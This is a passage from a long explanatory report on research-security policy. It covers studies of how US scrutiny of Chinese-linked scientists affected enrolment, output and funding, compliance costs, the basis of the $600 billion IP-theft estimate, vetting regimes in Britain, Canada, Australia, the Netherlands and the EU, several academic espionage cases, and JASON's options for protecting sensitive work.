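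The team estimated that the United States had lost about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students by 2019. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became about 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States.

Established researchers were also affected. The team matched 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States with 228,139 others. The Chinese group's output fell by 8–11% relative to the rest, depending on the measure, and its members were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Output fell about as much among those with no visible professional tie to China. A search for undisclosed ties should not have affected these researchers, so the team thinks perceived hostility drove much of the change.

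The share of references that research teams in China gave to American papers fell about 6.5% below its previous level, measured against their citations of British papers. American teams cited Chinese work as often as before. This makes the 10% fall in citations in Jia and colleagues' study harder to interpret. Scientists with Chinese co-authors probably have more readers in China, so they may have lost citations because those readers turned away from American work, not because their papers got worse. Jia and colleagues said they could not tell these explanations apart.

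### Lost grants and new subjects

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues in 2009–13 to 13,685 who had collaborated only with scientists in other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. The first group's funding from all sources fell by 10.8%, though that estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second.

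Many scientists changed their research topics. Gang Chen, the MIT engineer whose prosecution was dropped, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Among scientists who switched topics, those with Chinese co-authors lost no more federal funding than the comparison group. But switching did not protect the funding of scientists of Asian descent, junior researchers or people in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology.

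The study measures grants won, so it cannot separate scientists whom an agency turned down from those who were too worried to apply. The survey by Xie and colleagues suggests that many intended not to apply. This matters because an agency could correct unfair reviews itself, but would have to regain scientists' trust before they applied again.

### How much of this did scrutiny cause?

| Other possible cause | Xie and colleagues: departures | Jia and colleagues: output | Flynn and colleagues: students and output | Li and colleagues: funding |
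|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Can't separate it | Partly: the fall began in 2019 | Rules it out: data end in 2019 | Only weakly |
| Visa policy | Can't separate it | Can't separate it | Partly: the fall began before the 2018 restrictions | Can't separate it |
| Funding cuts that hit everyone | Can't separate them | Cancel out | Cancel out | Cancel out |
| China's growing pull | Can't separate it | Partly: few scientists moved | Partly: students chose other English-speaking countries | Only weakly |

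The pandemic is a serious problem for a comparison based on Chinese co-authors. China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries, so the pandemic probably disrupted the work of Americans who relied on Chinese laboratories more than that of Americans who relied on laboratories in most other countries. Jia and colleagues found that the fall had begun in 2019, and that leaving out papers about COVID-19 did not change the result. But two of the three years they studied after the NIH letter were pandemic years.

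The pandemic doesn't affect Flynn and colleagues' results, but the changes they found began in 2016, two years before the NIH letters and the China Initiative. Investigations therefore can't have started the decline, though they may have deepened it. The evidence fits a reaction to the broader political climate. Enrolment of Chinese students fell in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones, and refusal rates for student visas did not jump in 2016. Applications show a similar split, but the team had figures from only one university in each group of states.

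The number of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors rose between 2018 and 2025, so their falling share of China's output does not by itself show that foreign scientists were abandoning China. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, reports that Chinese output grew from about 604,000 papers to 1.31 million over that period, while papers with only Chinese addresses grew from 464,000 to 1.08 million. The rest, which had foreign co-authors, therefore rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, while their share of the total fell from 23% to 18%.

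Wagner also found that the share fell least in fields with obvious military uses, such as engineering and computer science, and most in fields such as psychology and nursing. If security rules had driven the change, we would expect the opposite pattern, though Wagner does not claim to have measured the effect of any policy. Li and colleagues found the heaviest losses in sensitive fields, but they followed American researchers, whereas Wagner counted China's papers with partners anywhere in the world. A Chinese engineer who replaced an American co-author with a German one would not change Wagner's total.

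None of these studies provides much evidence about the effects of the 2025 and 2026 rules, or can separate those effects from the effects of the second Trump administration's cuts to research funding. The Pentagon's list allows a better test. Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities were added recently, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). Researchers could compare Americans who worked with those two universities to Americans who worked with similar unlisted Chinese universities. Both groups would face the same visa rules and the same pull from China, so a gap that opened after the listing would be good evidence that the listing caused it. Papers take a year or more to appear, so the results would not come quickly.

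### NIH's statement to Asian-American researchers

In June 2024 a panel advising the Department of Homeland Security on foreign influence in universities concluded that the China Initiative, and the scrutiny and perceived bias that came with it, had "a chilling effect on the research community". The panel recommended that the department work with universities and Asian-American groups to limit harm to academics.

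Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH's director, cited the report in a statement to Asian-American, Asian immigrant and Asian researchers that August. She supported the agency's efforts against serious breaches of integrity instigated by the Chinese government. According to *Pandora's Box*, an editorial on the politicising of health research, she also acknowledged that government actions had had the "unintended consequences" of creating a difficult climate for these researchers, who might feel "targeted and alienated". She promised to repair relationships and pointed to a new chart showing how NIH would assess possible foreign interference.

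NIH would not call the statement an apology, according to Report on Research Compliance's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger* (2024). The agency said that it had taken no part in the China Initiative and that it looked at specific actions rather than countries. The distinction is fair, but it probably meant little to a scientist who had received an NIH inquiry and read about arrests in the same month.

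Peter Zeidenberg, a lawyer who has defended many of the accused scientists, read the statement as an implicit admission that NIH's earlier approach had been badly conceived. He said that many researchers had named their foreign grants elsewhere in the same applications, for example in lists of their papers, so they plainly had not meant to hide them. He also said that his client Qing Wang, the Cleveland Clinic geneticist whose charges prosecutors dropped, had published about a dozen papers a year but could not find work in the United States afterwards and went back to China. Zeidenberg is an advocate for his clients, but his complaint is hard to dismiss when an agency counts every omission as a serious violation, intentional or not.

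### The compliance bill

The best-known estimate of what universities spend comes from COGR, an association of research universities. In 2022 it asked its members what the new federal disclosure rules would cost them in the first year. The average was over $100,000 for smaller institutions and over $400,000 for medium-sized and large ones. COGR expected the national total to exceed $50 million and much of the cost to recur every year.

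These forecasts came from institutions that would have preferred lighter rules, so they may be too high. But they also omit the costs of the annual talent-programme certifications, the compulsory training and the Pentagon's present matrix, which all came later, and of the August 2026 audits, for which 30 universities had two weeks. Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* pointed out that losing Pentagon money could close entire research groups, so those universities had good reason to assign highly paid staff to the audits.

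Budgets seldom include scientists' time. If 100,000 researchers each spent four extra hours on forms and training, at $100 an hour, the total would be $40 million a year. Some of Jia and colleagues' interviewees also said they checked repeatedly with administrators because the rules on collaboration kept changing.

Small institutions pay more for compliance per dollar of research. A college with $20 million of research that spends $100,000 on compliance uses 0.5% of its research spending, while a university with $800 million that spends $400,000 uses 0.05%. Congress and the agencies have reduced the burden on smaller institutions by requiring a full research security programme only above $50 million a year in federal science money, but a chemist at a small college still fills in the same forms as Anna Keller. Many universities cannot simply pass on the added cost, because in 1991 the government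 limited the administrative costs it would reimburse to 26% of a grant's main direct costs, and they had reached that limit before the new rules arrived.

Delays are harder to measure, and nobody seems to have published a national figure. A 45-day background check for a visitor to a national laboratory does little harm if his host plans for it. If it makes him miss his slot at an X-ray source, he may wait months for another, which is a long delay for a doctoral student with only a few years to finish.

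### Where the $600 billion figure comes from

Officials often weigh these harms against the claim that intellectual property theft costs the United States $225 billion to $600 billion a year. The FBI has used that range in warnings about China. The range comes from a 2017 report by the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China. The commission calculated it by adding three estimates together.

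| Type of loss | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | A fifth of the estimated value of the fakes |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.1% of national income |
| Stolen trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion | 1–3% of national income |

Trade secrets make up about four-fifths of the low total and nine-tenths of the high one. The commission took the 1–3% from a 2014 report by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe.org, a group that helps companies protect intellectual property. Rather than counting thefts, that report used estimates for other illicit activities, including tax evasion, corruption and drug trafficking, as a guide to how large trade-secret theft might be. Most of each total is therefore based on a comparison with other crimes, several of which are also hard to measure.

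Even if the total were right, it would be the wrong number for judging research security. It covers thieves from every country, including the United States, and combines theft by insiders with hacking and counterfeit goods. It also doesn't list universities separately.

Earlier figures were no better. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office could not find the data behind any of three widely quoted government estimates of losses from counterfeiting, including an FBI figure of $200–250 billion a year.

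Individual cases give firmer numbers. In 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel recruited an engineer at the Austrian branch of American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, to steal the software that controlled its turbines. Sinovel, which had been the company's biggest customer, stopped paying it. American Superconductor cut almost 700 jobs, and after a jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, the judge put the loss at more than $550 million.

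But judges can struggle to put a dollar value on a theft when the owner still has the secret and no copy has reached the market. Xiaorong You, a chemist convicted of economic espionage, took formulas for can coatings that had cost their owners nearly $120 million to develop. In 2023 an appeals court upheld her convictions but ordered a new sentencing because the trial judge had miscalculated the loss.

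The disclosure rules cost $50 million a year, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented one theft the size of Sinovel's every eleven years. They would not have prevented the Sinovel theft itself, because the engineer worked for a company in Austria and would never have filled in an American grant form. The $50 million also excludes whatever science loses when researchers leave or drop a collaboration.

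### Damage that stays hidden

In February 2022, H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued in *The China Initiative must end* that the illegal activity uncovered had not been worth the heartache and expense. He saw very little evidence that trade secrets had reached China prematurely.

Security officials reply that outsiders should not expect to see such evidence. Intelligence agencies classify their assessments of the damage a spy has done. Companies keep quiet to protect their share price, and a university may never learn that a visitor took home an unpublished method. The harm can also take years to appear. A new jet engine takes a decade or more to develop, so know-how that left an American laboratory in 2016 might not appear in an aircraft until 2030. By then, nobody could easily separate what Chinese engineers took from what they worked out themselves.

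This is a reasonable argument against measuring the harm by the small number of convictions. But it can't establish how large the harm is, because it fits a small hidden loss as well as an enormous one. Officials with access to classified assessments may know which is closer to the truth, but voters and scientists have to take their word for it.

Security officials can also object that the academic studies may count a policy's intended effects as losses. When an American missile-materials expert stops working with a Chinese military university, her output may fall, and Li and colleagues would record a loss even though the policy had done what it was meant to do. The objection is weaker for Jia and colleagues' study, because they found losses across the life sciences, including fields with little connection to national security.

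Losses to science can also take years to appear. A Chinese student who chose Toronto over Michigan in 2017 would have spent about five years on a doctorate and several more in junior posts, and might only now be starting a laboratory in Canada.

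## How do other countries handle the problem?

Canada, Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and the European Union have also written or tightened research security rules. They share most of the US government's concerns, but they differ in what triggers a check and in whether a ministry, a funder or the university decides.

| System | What triggers a check | Who decides | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK vetting scheme | A citizen of a non-exempt country wants to study or research a sensitive subject | The Foreign Office | 28,370 approvals and 1,343 refusals in 2025 |
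| Canadian funding rule | A grant application aims to advance a listed technology | Federal funders, starting from researchers' signed statements | 103 listed institutions when it began |
| Australian guidelines | The university's own view of the risk | The university | Each university keeps its own records |
| Dutch screening bill | A person seeks access to listed sensitive knowledge | The government | About 8,000 checks a year expected |
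| EU recommendation | Whatever each country or university chooses | Member states and universities | Not binding |

### Vetting foreign postgraduates in Britain

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers to get a certificate before they can apply for a visa or start work. The scheme covers subjects that could help someone build advanced conventional weapons, weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. If Anna Keller's doctoral student from Shanghai wanted to spend his year in a British battery laboratory, he would probably have to describe his project on a free online form and wait for the Foreign Office to approve it.

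Britain publishes more about its refusals than most countries do. The 2025 figures come from the government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Applicants | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| Researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| All | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

The government does not explain why it refuses researchers more often. The researchers may work closer to sensitive technology, or their longer careers may include more employers that officials object to.

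The Foreign Office turned down 13 people in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures that the Guardian obtained and EdCentral (2023) reposted. The rise is poor evidence that more spies were applying, because ministers extended the scheme in 2020 and 2021 to more subjects and to researchers as well as students. Applications also rose from about 17,000 in 2017 to more than 49,000 in 2022. The 2022 total comes from a minister's answer published by Parallel Parliament (2022).

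Ministers do not publish the scheme's decisions by nationality because they consider it "country-agnostic", according to Parallel Parliament (2023). But it exempts citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* (2022) reported that most people who need clearance come from China and India. Without figures by nationality, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat a Chinese chemist and an Indian chemist with similar records the same way.

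Delays hurt honest applicants most. In a Commons debate that Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, the minister Seema Malhotra said officials processed about 98% of applications within 30 working days. At about 35,000 applications a year, some 700 take longer. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, knew of waits of up to six months. She said a tenth of the university's ATAS students had had their start dates affected. This can happen even when officials meet their target, because a certificate that arrives on day 29 may still come after term has begun. She had also heard of companies that withdrew from university projects because they could not wait.

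Nobody can tell from these numbers how many of the 1,343 refusals were right, because officials do not find out what the people Britain refused would have done in the laboratory. The scheme also does not cover British citizens, people from exempt countries or anyone a foreign service recruits after they arrive.

### MI5's warning about a Chinese funder

When the question is about a partnership rather than a person, British universities mostly decide for themselves. Since March 2022 they have been able to ask a government advice team about the security risks of a particular collaboration and the regulations that apply to it, according to the UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). The Research Collaboration Advice Team works with institutions voluntarily and has no enforcement powers, so it mainly helps universities that already have doubts about a partner.

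On 30 September 2026 MI5, the UK's domestic security service, publicly warned that the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI) had "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security and existed mainly to fund research that improved the ministry's ability to spy. More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects it funded, on subjects including artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding information inside other messages or objects). It was the first time MI5 had independently published such an alert, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

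MI5 said that many of the academics would have acted in good faith, unaware of the institute's ties. If so, those academics were not recruited insiders. Some may not have had an undisclosed tie at all, because a British scientist who works with a friend at a Chinese university may never learn who pays for the friend's half of the project.

Under section 3 of the National Security Act 2023, a person can commit an offence by materially assisting a foreign intelligence service if they ought reasonably to know that their conduct would do so. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) pointed out that, because of the alert, anyone working on CGTRI-funded research can now be said to meet the "ought reasonably to know" test. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, told universities to help their staff end all arrangements with the institute.

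Those arrangements are harder to find. As Wonkhe noted, Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, and the ultimate source of an overseas partner's money is very hard to trace. A university could search its staff's papers for the institute's name and another translation of it, "China Academy of General Technology", but this would find only papers that name it as a funder.

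MI5 published its conclusion but not the intelligence behind it, so outsiders must take the link to the ministry largely on trust. Defenders of open research could add that China's spies can read published papers on steganography no matter who funded the research. But a funder also chooses which questions researchers work on and may receive unpublished work.

Britain's new foreign influence register would probably not have exposed CGTRI either. Since July 2025, people have had to register political influence work they do for any foreign state, and a much wider range of activities if they act for a state on the "enhanced tier". That tier covered only Iran and Russia when the scheme began, according to Education Hub's *The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), after a long argument over whether to add China. CGTRI is also part of a state-owned conglomerate, according to Times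 Higher Education's *MI5 issues China espionage warning to UK universities* (2026). University of Warwick guidance indicates that the scheme generally leaves out state-owned companies.

The public register held 11 registrations by 5 March 2026, according to an answer from Jarvis on Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026). The real total may be higher because the government does not normally publish enhanced-tier entries. An agent who wants to stay secret will not register, but prosecutors could charge him with failing to register even if they couldn't prove what he passed on.

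### Canada's two lists

In January 2024 the Canadian government published a list of sensitive technologies in 11 broad areas and a list of 103 research institutions connected to foreign militaries or security services. Of the institutions, 85 were Chinese, 12 Iranian and six Russian. Since May 2024 Canada's main federal research funders have rejected applications for projects that aim to advance a listed technology if any researcher on the project has a post at a listed institution or receives support from one.

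Suppose Keller moved to Toronto and taught each July at a listed university. The funders would reject her proposal for a new kind of battery, because advanced energy storage is on the technology list. They could still fund her study of how households recycle old batteries, because it uses existing technology without advancing it. She could also resign from the July post before applying, because the rule covers only current ties.

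This makes the Canadian rule narrower than the Pentagon's, which bans collaboration with institutions on its Section 1286 list in fundamental research on any subject. A Canadian historian can keep a visiting post at a university on Canada's list without losing her grant. Scientists also know before they apply which subjects and institutions the rule covers.

Like the American forms, the rule relies first on researchers' own signed statements. It does not cover research that companies fund themselves or staff in the government's laboratories.

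An older Canadian check examines individual cases more closely. Since 2021, university researchers seeking certain federal grants for work with companies have had to complete a risk assessment, and funders send worrying applications to national security agencies. In roughly the first year, funders referred 48 applications, about 4% of the total, and refused most of them. This takes longer than checking a list, but it lets officials consider partners that nobody has listed yet.

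### Australia's jointly written guidelines

In 2019 the Australian government and the country's universities set up a joint taskforce on foreign interference. It published guidelines that November and revised them in 2021. Under the guidelines, each university is expected to make a senior executive responsible for the risk, investigate foreign partners before signing agreements, and have staff in exposed fields declare foreign posts and funding. The university decides which staff and partners to examine more closely.

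Australia's guidelines are not law, so a dean need not apply a rule meant for missile engines to a project on wheat genetics. Universities helped write the guidelines, so they have less reason to treat them as an imposition. But Australian universities earn a great deal from foreign students' fees, and investigating a large Chinese partner may put some of that income at risk. Two universities can also read the same guidelines and reach opposite decisions about the same partner.

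The Australian government can also intervene directly. In 2020 the education minister refused five research grants on security advice. Under a law passed that year, public universities must notify the government of certain agreements with foreign governments and the universities they control, and the foreign minister can cancel those agreements. Since a 2024 reform, scientists may also need a permit to share some military and dual-use technology with a foreign citizen inside Australia, a requirement similar to the American deemed-export rule.

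### The Dutch bill and the EU recommendation

The Netherlands plans to move some vetting decisions from universities to the state. Dutch universities now assess most foreign researchers and partners themselves, and since 2022 they have been able to ask a national contact point for advice. Under a draft law published for consultation in 2025, the state would vet people before they gained access to listed sensitive knowledge. Ministers expected about 8,000 checks a year and did not expect the law to take effect before 2027.

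Dutch officials have a legal reason to avoid naming countries in their rules. In 2012 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled that the government had unlawfully discriminated by barring Iranians from certain nuclear sites and courses. A rule based on which knowledge a person wants to use is easier to defend in court, but the government has to check many more people.

The EU's member states agreed on a common approach to research security in a Council recommendation in May 2024. They recommended that governments set up advice services, and that funders and universities assess the risks of international projects in proportion to the danger. They also recommended respecting academic freedom and not singling out countries. The recommendation is not binding, so a researcher turned away in one member state may find a laboratory without safeguards in another.

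The EU's own funding rules are less neutral about countries. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, bars organisations based in China from its "innovation actions", the projects closest to the market. A French university can therefore be told to treat all countries alike while its funder excludes organisations based in China from some projects.

### Xiangguo Qiu and Keding Cheng in Winnipeg

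Canada's best-known case involved two scientists who already had security clearances. Xiangguo Qiu led vaccine and antiviral research on dangerous viruses at the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg and had helped develop a treatment for Ebola. Her husband, Keding Cheng, was a biologist there.

In September 2018 the laboratory's security staff learned that a Chinese patent named Qiu as an inventor and might contain work done in Winnipeg. Investigators then found other problems, including a package sent to Cheng that year that was labelled "kitchen utensils" but held vials of mouse protein. The laboratory removed the couple in July 2019 and dismissed them in January 2021.

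The government's view of Qiu hardened, according to documents it released in 2024 after a long fight with Parliament. By mid-2020 the Canadian Security Intelligence Service had concluded that she had deliberately passed scientific knowledge and materials to China to benefit the Chinese government and herself. It cited her applications to Chinese talent programmes and her close work with Chinese institutions, including with military scientists, and it thought she had repeatedly lied about both.

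If the service is right, Qiu was a recruited insider. No court has tested its conclusion, and police had not charged either scientist by the time a parliamentary committee reported on the case in November 2024. Qiu may instead have shared her work too freely and then lied to protect her career, which would still have justified her dismissal.

The first clue was a public patent, which anyone could have found by searching Chinese filings for Qiu's name. The laboratory was slow to act on it. Six months later, in March 2019, it sent samples of Ebola and Nipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in a shipment that Qiu had helped arrange and managers had approved.

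### Two Russians in Tartu and Tromsø

Viacheslav Morozov, a Russian citizen, taught international politics at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The country's Internal Security Service arrested him in January 2024. That June a court convicted him of working for Russian military intelligence, the GRU, and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. He had gathered information about Estonian politics, security policy and the people involved, and delivered it on trips to Russia. Estonian officials said the GRU had recruited him decades earlier, when he was a student.

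A professor of Russian politics has good reason to visit Russia and ask officials about defence policy, so Morozov's espionage looked much like his ordinary work. The Estonian authorities did not publicly explain how they found him.

In 2021, a man using the false identity José Assis Giammaria joined a group studying hybrid threats at the Arctic University of Norway in Tromsø as an unpaid guest. Hybrid threats are the mix of sabotage, disinformation and other pressure that states use short of war. He claimed to be Brazilian, and he had earned degrees at two Canadian universities. His Norwegian host had accepted him on a Canadian academic's recommendation.

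Norwegian security police arrested a man in October 2022 on suspicion of being a Russian agent. Within days, the investigative journalist Christo Grozev of Bellingcat identified him as Mikhail Mikushin, a GRU officer. He later admitted to police that this was his name and that he was Russian. In August 2024, before any trial, Norway released him in a large prisoner exchange with Russia.

Mikushin's host university could hardly have discovered all this. His degrees were genuine, his referee was real, and he paid his own way, so there was no foreign grant to trace. If the university had phoned both Canadian departments, they would have confirmed that he had studied there.

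### A lidar professor in South Korea

A professor at KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, worked on lidar, the laser sensors that help driverless cars see. The Korean press identified him only by the surname Lee. China's Thousand Talents Plan selected him in 2017, and over the next two years or so he shared 72 research files with people at a Chinese university. According to Korean press reports, South Korea's intelligence service obtained the lead, and the science ministry took the case to prosecutors in 2020.

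He argued that the work was early-stage research, not industrial technology that the law protects, but the courts disagreed. The trial judge gave him a suspended sentence, but an appeals court replaced it with two years in prison, and the Supreme Court upheld that sentence in May 2024. In the United States, the same files might have led only to a charge of hiding his ties to the talent programme.

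### Checking before entry or asking afterwards

A border check happens only once, but it can stop someone before they learn anything, which matters because a government can't take back know-how. Qiu had moved to Canada more than twenty years before anyone noticed the patent, and Lee was a South Korean working in his own country, so vetting new foreign arrivals would have missed both.

Disclosure rules still apply after hiring and can cover citizens, and they might have given Lee's university an early reason to ask about China. They work badly against people like Morozov, whose employer already knew about his connections to Russia and whose only hidden tie was to the GRU.

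Technology lists leave a wider gap. Morozov and Mikushin both studied politics and security, which neither Britain's vetting scheme nor Canada's technology list covers. Adding politics to the lists would be a poor remedy, since thousands of students would face weapons-style vetting because of two known spies.

### Naming institutions or treating countries alike

With a list of named institutions like Canada's, an administrator can check a partner in a minute, and the scientist can see why a partner was refused. But a listed institution can send money through an unlisted one or use another name, and a new front organization stays off the list until an intelligence service finds it.

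Country-neutral rules can catch people whom a list of countries would miss. A check limited to Russian passports would have missed Mikushin, and it would have flagged Morozov along with every Russian academic who had fled the Kremlin. But neutral rules give universities little guidance about where to look. If administrators respond by quietly questioning only their Chinese applicants, the result will be the same profiling that a list of countries produces, and it will be harder to challenge.

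### Leaving the decision to the state or the university

Security services hold the most important information in the hardest cases. They exposed Morozov, Mikushin and apparently Lee, and no university could have learned from its own files that CGTRI worked for Chinese intelligence. But officials are less able than researchers to judge the science. A vetting officer with many forms to read may not know whether a project on heat-resistant ceramics is about missiles or kilns, while the laboratory's head could tell him in a phone call.

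A refusal by the state is also harder to contest than one by a university. Chamberlain found that staff on the Foreign Office's helpline did not know that the office ran ATAS, and the scheme's only contact point was a public email address. A university can explain its decision to the applicant and offer a different project, though it may be tempted to approve a partner who brings money.

Mixed systems can still fail when one side gets information too late. For more than four years before MI5 published its alert, British universities could ask the government's advisers about a partner, yet over 100 academics still worked on the institute's projects. Wonkhe inferred that the usual private conversations with university leaders had not been effective enough.

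## How can sensitive work be protected while the rest stays open?

Governments have four main ways to protect sensitive research while keeping the rest open. They can classify a small amount of work, grade each project by its risk, bar certain institutions or countries, or require researchers to disclose their foreign ties and accept conditions on them. Most countries combine these methods.

JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, made a detailed case for keeping most research open in two reports that NSF commissioned. *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) drew on both classified and public evidence. JASON found enough confirmed cases of improper rewards, deception, coercion and theft to justify a response, but described the scale of the problem as "poorly defined". *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) proposed a way to identify the few projects that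 need protection.

### A visiting scholar and an Army grant

Ruth Adler, a fictional professor of machine learning, has an Army grant to study how software can recognise objects in fog. It is fundamental research, and she plans to publish all of it. A charity pays for her other project, on finding tumours in medical scans.

Zhao Ming, a lecturer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, wants to spend a year in her laboratory on a Chinese government scholarship. His university is on the Section 1286 list. He would work mainly on the scans and attend the group's weekly meetings. Nobody has any evidence that he is a recruited insider.

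| Design | Allowed | Refused | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a little | Zhao can join both projects | Any part for him in tests on secret drone images | The secure site |
| Grade each project | He can join the scans and the early fog research | Access to fog software adapted for a military camera | How close the software is to military use |
| Bar institutions | He can work on the scans, though this may complicate Adler's later Army proposals | Any role in the Army project | Adler's co-authors, posts and foreign money |
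| Disclose and mitigate | He can join either project on agreed conditions | A contract that demands secrecy or unpublished data | His reports home and the files he opens |

### Classify a little and leave the rest open

In 2019 JASON recommended protecting narrow areas of research strictly, by classifying them. In keeping with NSDD-189, the Army would decide before making the award whether any of Adler's work had to be classified. General methods for recognising objects in fog would probably stay open. If the Army wanted her to test them on classified images from a particular drone, she would do so in a secure building, and most of her own students would be excluded along with Zhao.

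With this design, everyone knows which work is restricted, and nobody in the open laboratory has to judge a colleague's loyalty. It also avoids restricting research before anyone knows what it is good for. JASON gave the example of invisibility cloaks, which researchers once hoped to make from finely patterned materials. Large cloaks proved unfeasible, but the work helped engineers develop antennas for 5G phones. If the government had classified the field because of its military promise, fewer outsiders could have pointed out the flaws or found the other use.

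Classification does not protect valuable work that falls outside it, such as Adler's unpublished training methods. Even the Corson panel, whose 1982 study led to NSDD-189, described a small "gray area" of university research that needed limits short of classification. The government has a label for such material, Controlled Unclassified Information, but JASON thought it a poor fit for university science. Anyone who holds information with this label must use computers that meet a standard with 110 security requirements, and some universities have said they will refuse grants that carry it.

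### Grade each project by its risk

JASON's second report addresses the gray area by defining research as sensitive if releasing information about it could have a "significant, direct, and predictable" effect on national security. JASON wanted NSF to apply that test to individual projects, because a field such as quantum sensing includes both harmless theory and devices with obvious military uses. Its plan has four steps.

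1. The lead scientist states in the proposal what the results could be used for and how close the technology is to working in practice.
2. An NSF programme officer checks that answer, with advice from colleagues who understand national security.
3. If the project is sensitive, the scientist, the university and NSF agree on measures in proportion to the risk, such as a narrower scope, more frequent reports or better computer security.
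4. For a few highly sensitive projects, NSF can add controls, such as approving papers before publication or limiting who takes part. It can also decline to fund the work or refer it to the Pentagon.

If the Army used this method, Adler's fog research would probably count as low-risk while she tested general ideas on public photographs. It would become sensitive once she began adapting the software to a military drone's camera. The Army could then ask her to keep that code on a separate server, and Zhao could continue the scans.

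JASON also wanted officials to ask whether a restriction would help the United States. American researchers can bear the burden in fields where they are far ahead, but where the competition is close, the restriction may slow them more than it slows their rivals.

Project grading depends heavily on judgements by people who may not be well placed to make them. Adler wants the grant, so she has a reason to describe her work as harmless, and JASON acknowledged that NSF lacked the security expertise to check such descriptions across all its programmes. Adler's project would also need a check at least once a year, more often than the three to five years JASON thought was a good starting point. JASON suggested that interval partly because turning an idea into a working technology usually takes a long time and a lot of money, which is less true of machine learning, where a company can build a published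 method into a product within months.

The staff time needed for screening depends on how many projects need a close look. Suppose NSF receives 40,000 proposals a year and a programme officer spends 15 minutes on each. If 2% need another 20 hours each, screening takes 26,000 hours a year, or about 13 full-time staff. If 20% need the extra time, it takes about 85 full-time staff.

The alternative is a list of sensitive subjects like the one the Energy Department keeps for its laboratories, where experts sort topics into green, yellow and red. JASON found that the list took a lot of work to maintain, and that the same project could face extra controls or not depending on whether its author called it robotics or AI.

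### Bar institutions or countries

The Pentagon's rule depends on Zhao's employer, regardless of his research topic. If Adler's Army proposal included research with him, the Pentagon could not fund it without a waiver. The rule is less clear about the scans. The Department of War (2026) defines a prohibited collaboration as research identified in the proposal that the team will conduct with a listed entity or its employees. Under that definition, Adler could work with Zhao on a charity's project, but she would have to decide whether he could stay in the room when her students discussed fog.

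A joint paper on tumours would also affect her next Army proposal, because Zhao would be a co-author from a listed university. The Pentagon would then require mitigation, though under its own rules co-authorship should not be a basis for rejection. An assistant secretary can waive Congress's ban for a particular grant if doing so serves national security. A ban on a whole country would exclude Zhao even if he came from an unlisted Chinese university.

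An administrator can apply such rules quickly, without relying on Adler's honesty or an official's guess about future uses. The rules also account for the pressure that honest people can face. Zhao has a job to go back to, and his university could ask him for Adler's unpublished methods, whatever he intended when he left.

But the ban treats tumour detection and drone vision alike, and it would miss a recruited insider who was American or came from an unlisted university. Philip Altbach, who studies universities at Boston College, would rather vet partnerships with Chinese researchers than end them, Times Higher Education reported. He argued that these partnerships matter more as Chinese research improves.

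Ending a partnership can also hurt people who had no part in the risk. In 2026 Australia's foreign minister closed a joint science college run by the Australian National University and Shandong University, citing national security. The college opened in 2022 with 61 students and had room for 1,200. In August the government was still working out whether the Chinese students could finish their degrees.

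### Require disclosure and manage the risk

In its first report, JASON called disclosure "our main defense against foreign influence". Under this design, Adler would tell her university and the Army about the visit. Zhao would hand over his scholarship contract and say whether he had to report home on his work. JASON thought the head of a laboratory should decide what such a visitor may include in those reports. The university might then give him an account that cannot open the Army project's files.

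Disclosure also makes researchers harder to blackmail. A sponsor who insists on a secret contract can later threaten to expose the researcher who signed it, but that threat is weak if the employer already has a copy.

JASON's members also considered what would happen if the intelligence agencies had overstated the danger. They concluded that their recommendations would do little harm, because fuller reporting of outside work would make universities fairer in any case. AIP reported that NSF agreed with the recommendations in March 2020.

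A recruited insider will lie. If an intelligence officer has given Zhao instructions, his scholarship contract will not include them. Limiting which files he can open would still protect the Army project, but it would not stop him from passing on what he heard at meetings.

JASON wanted institutions to treat a failure to disclose as they treat invented data or plagiarism. Federal misconduct rules require proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so a university that applied the same standard to disclosure would clear a professor who had made an honest mistake. NIH's count of serious violations does not separate honest mistakes from deliberate or reckless failures to disclose.

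### How the exemption narrowed in 2026

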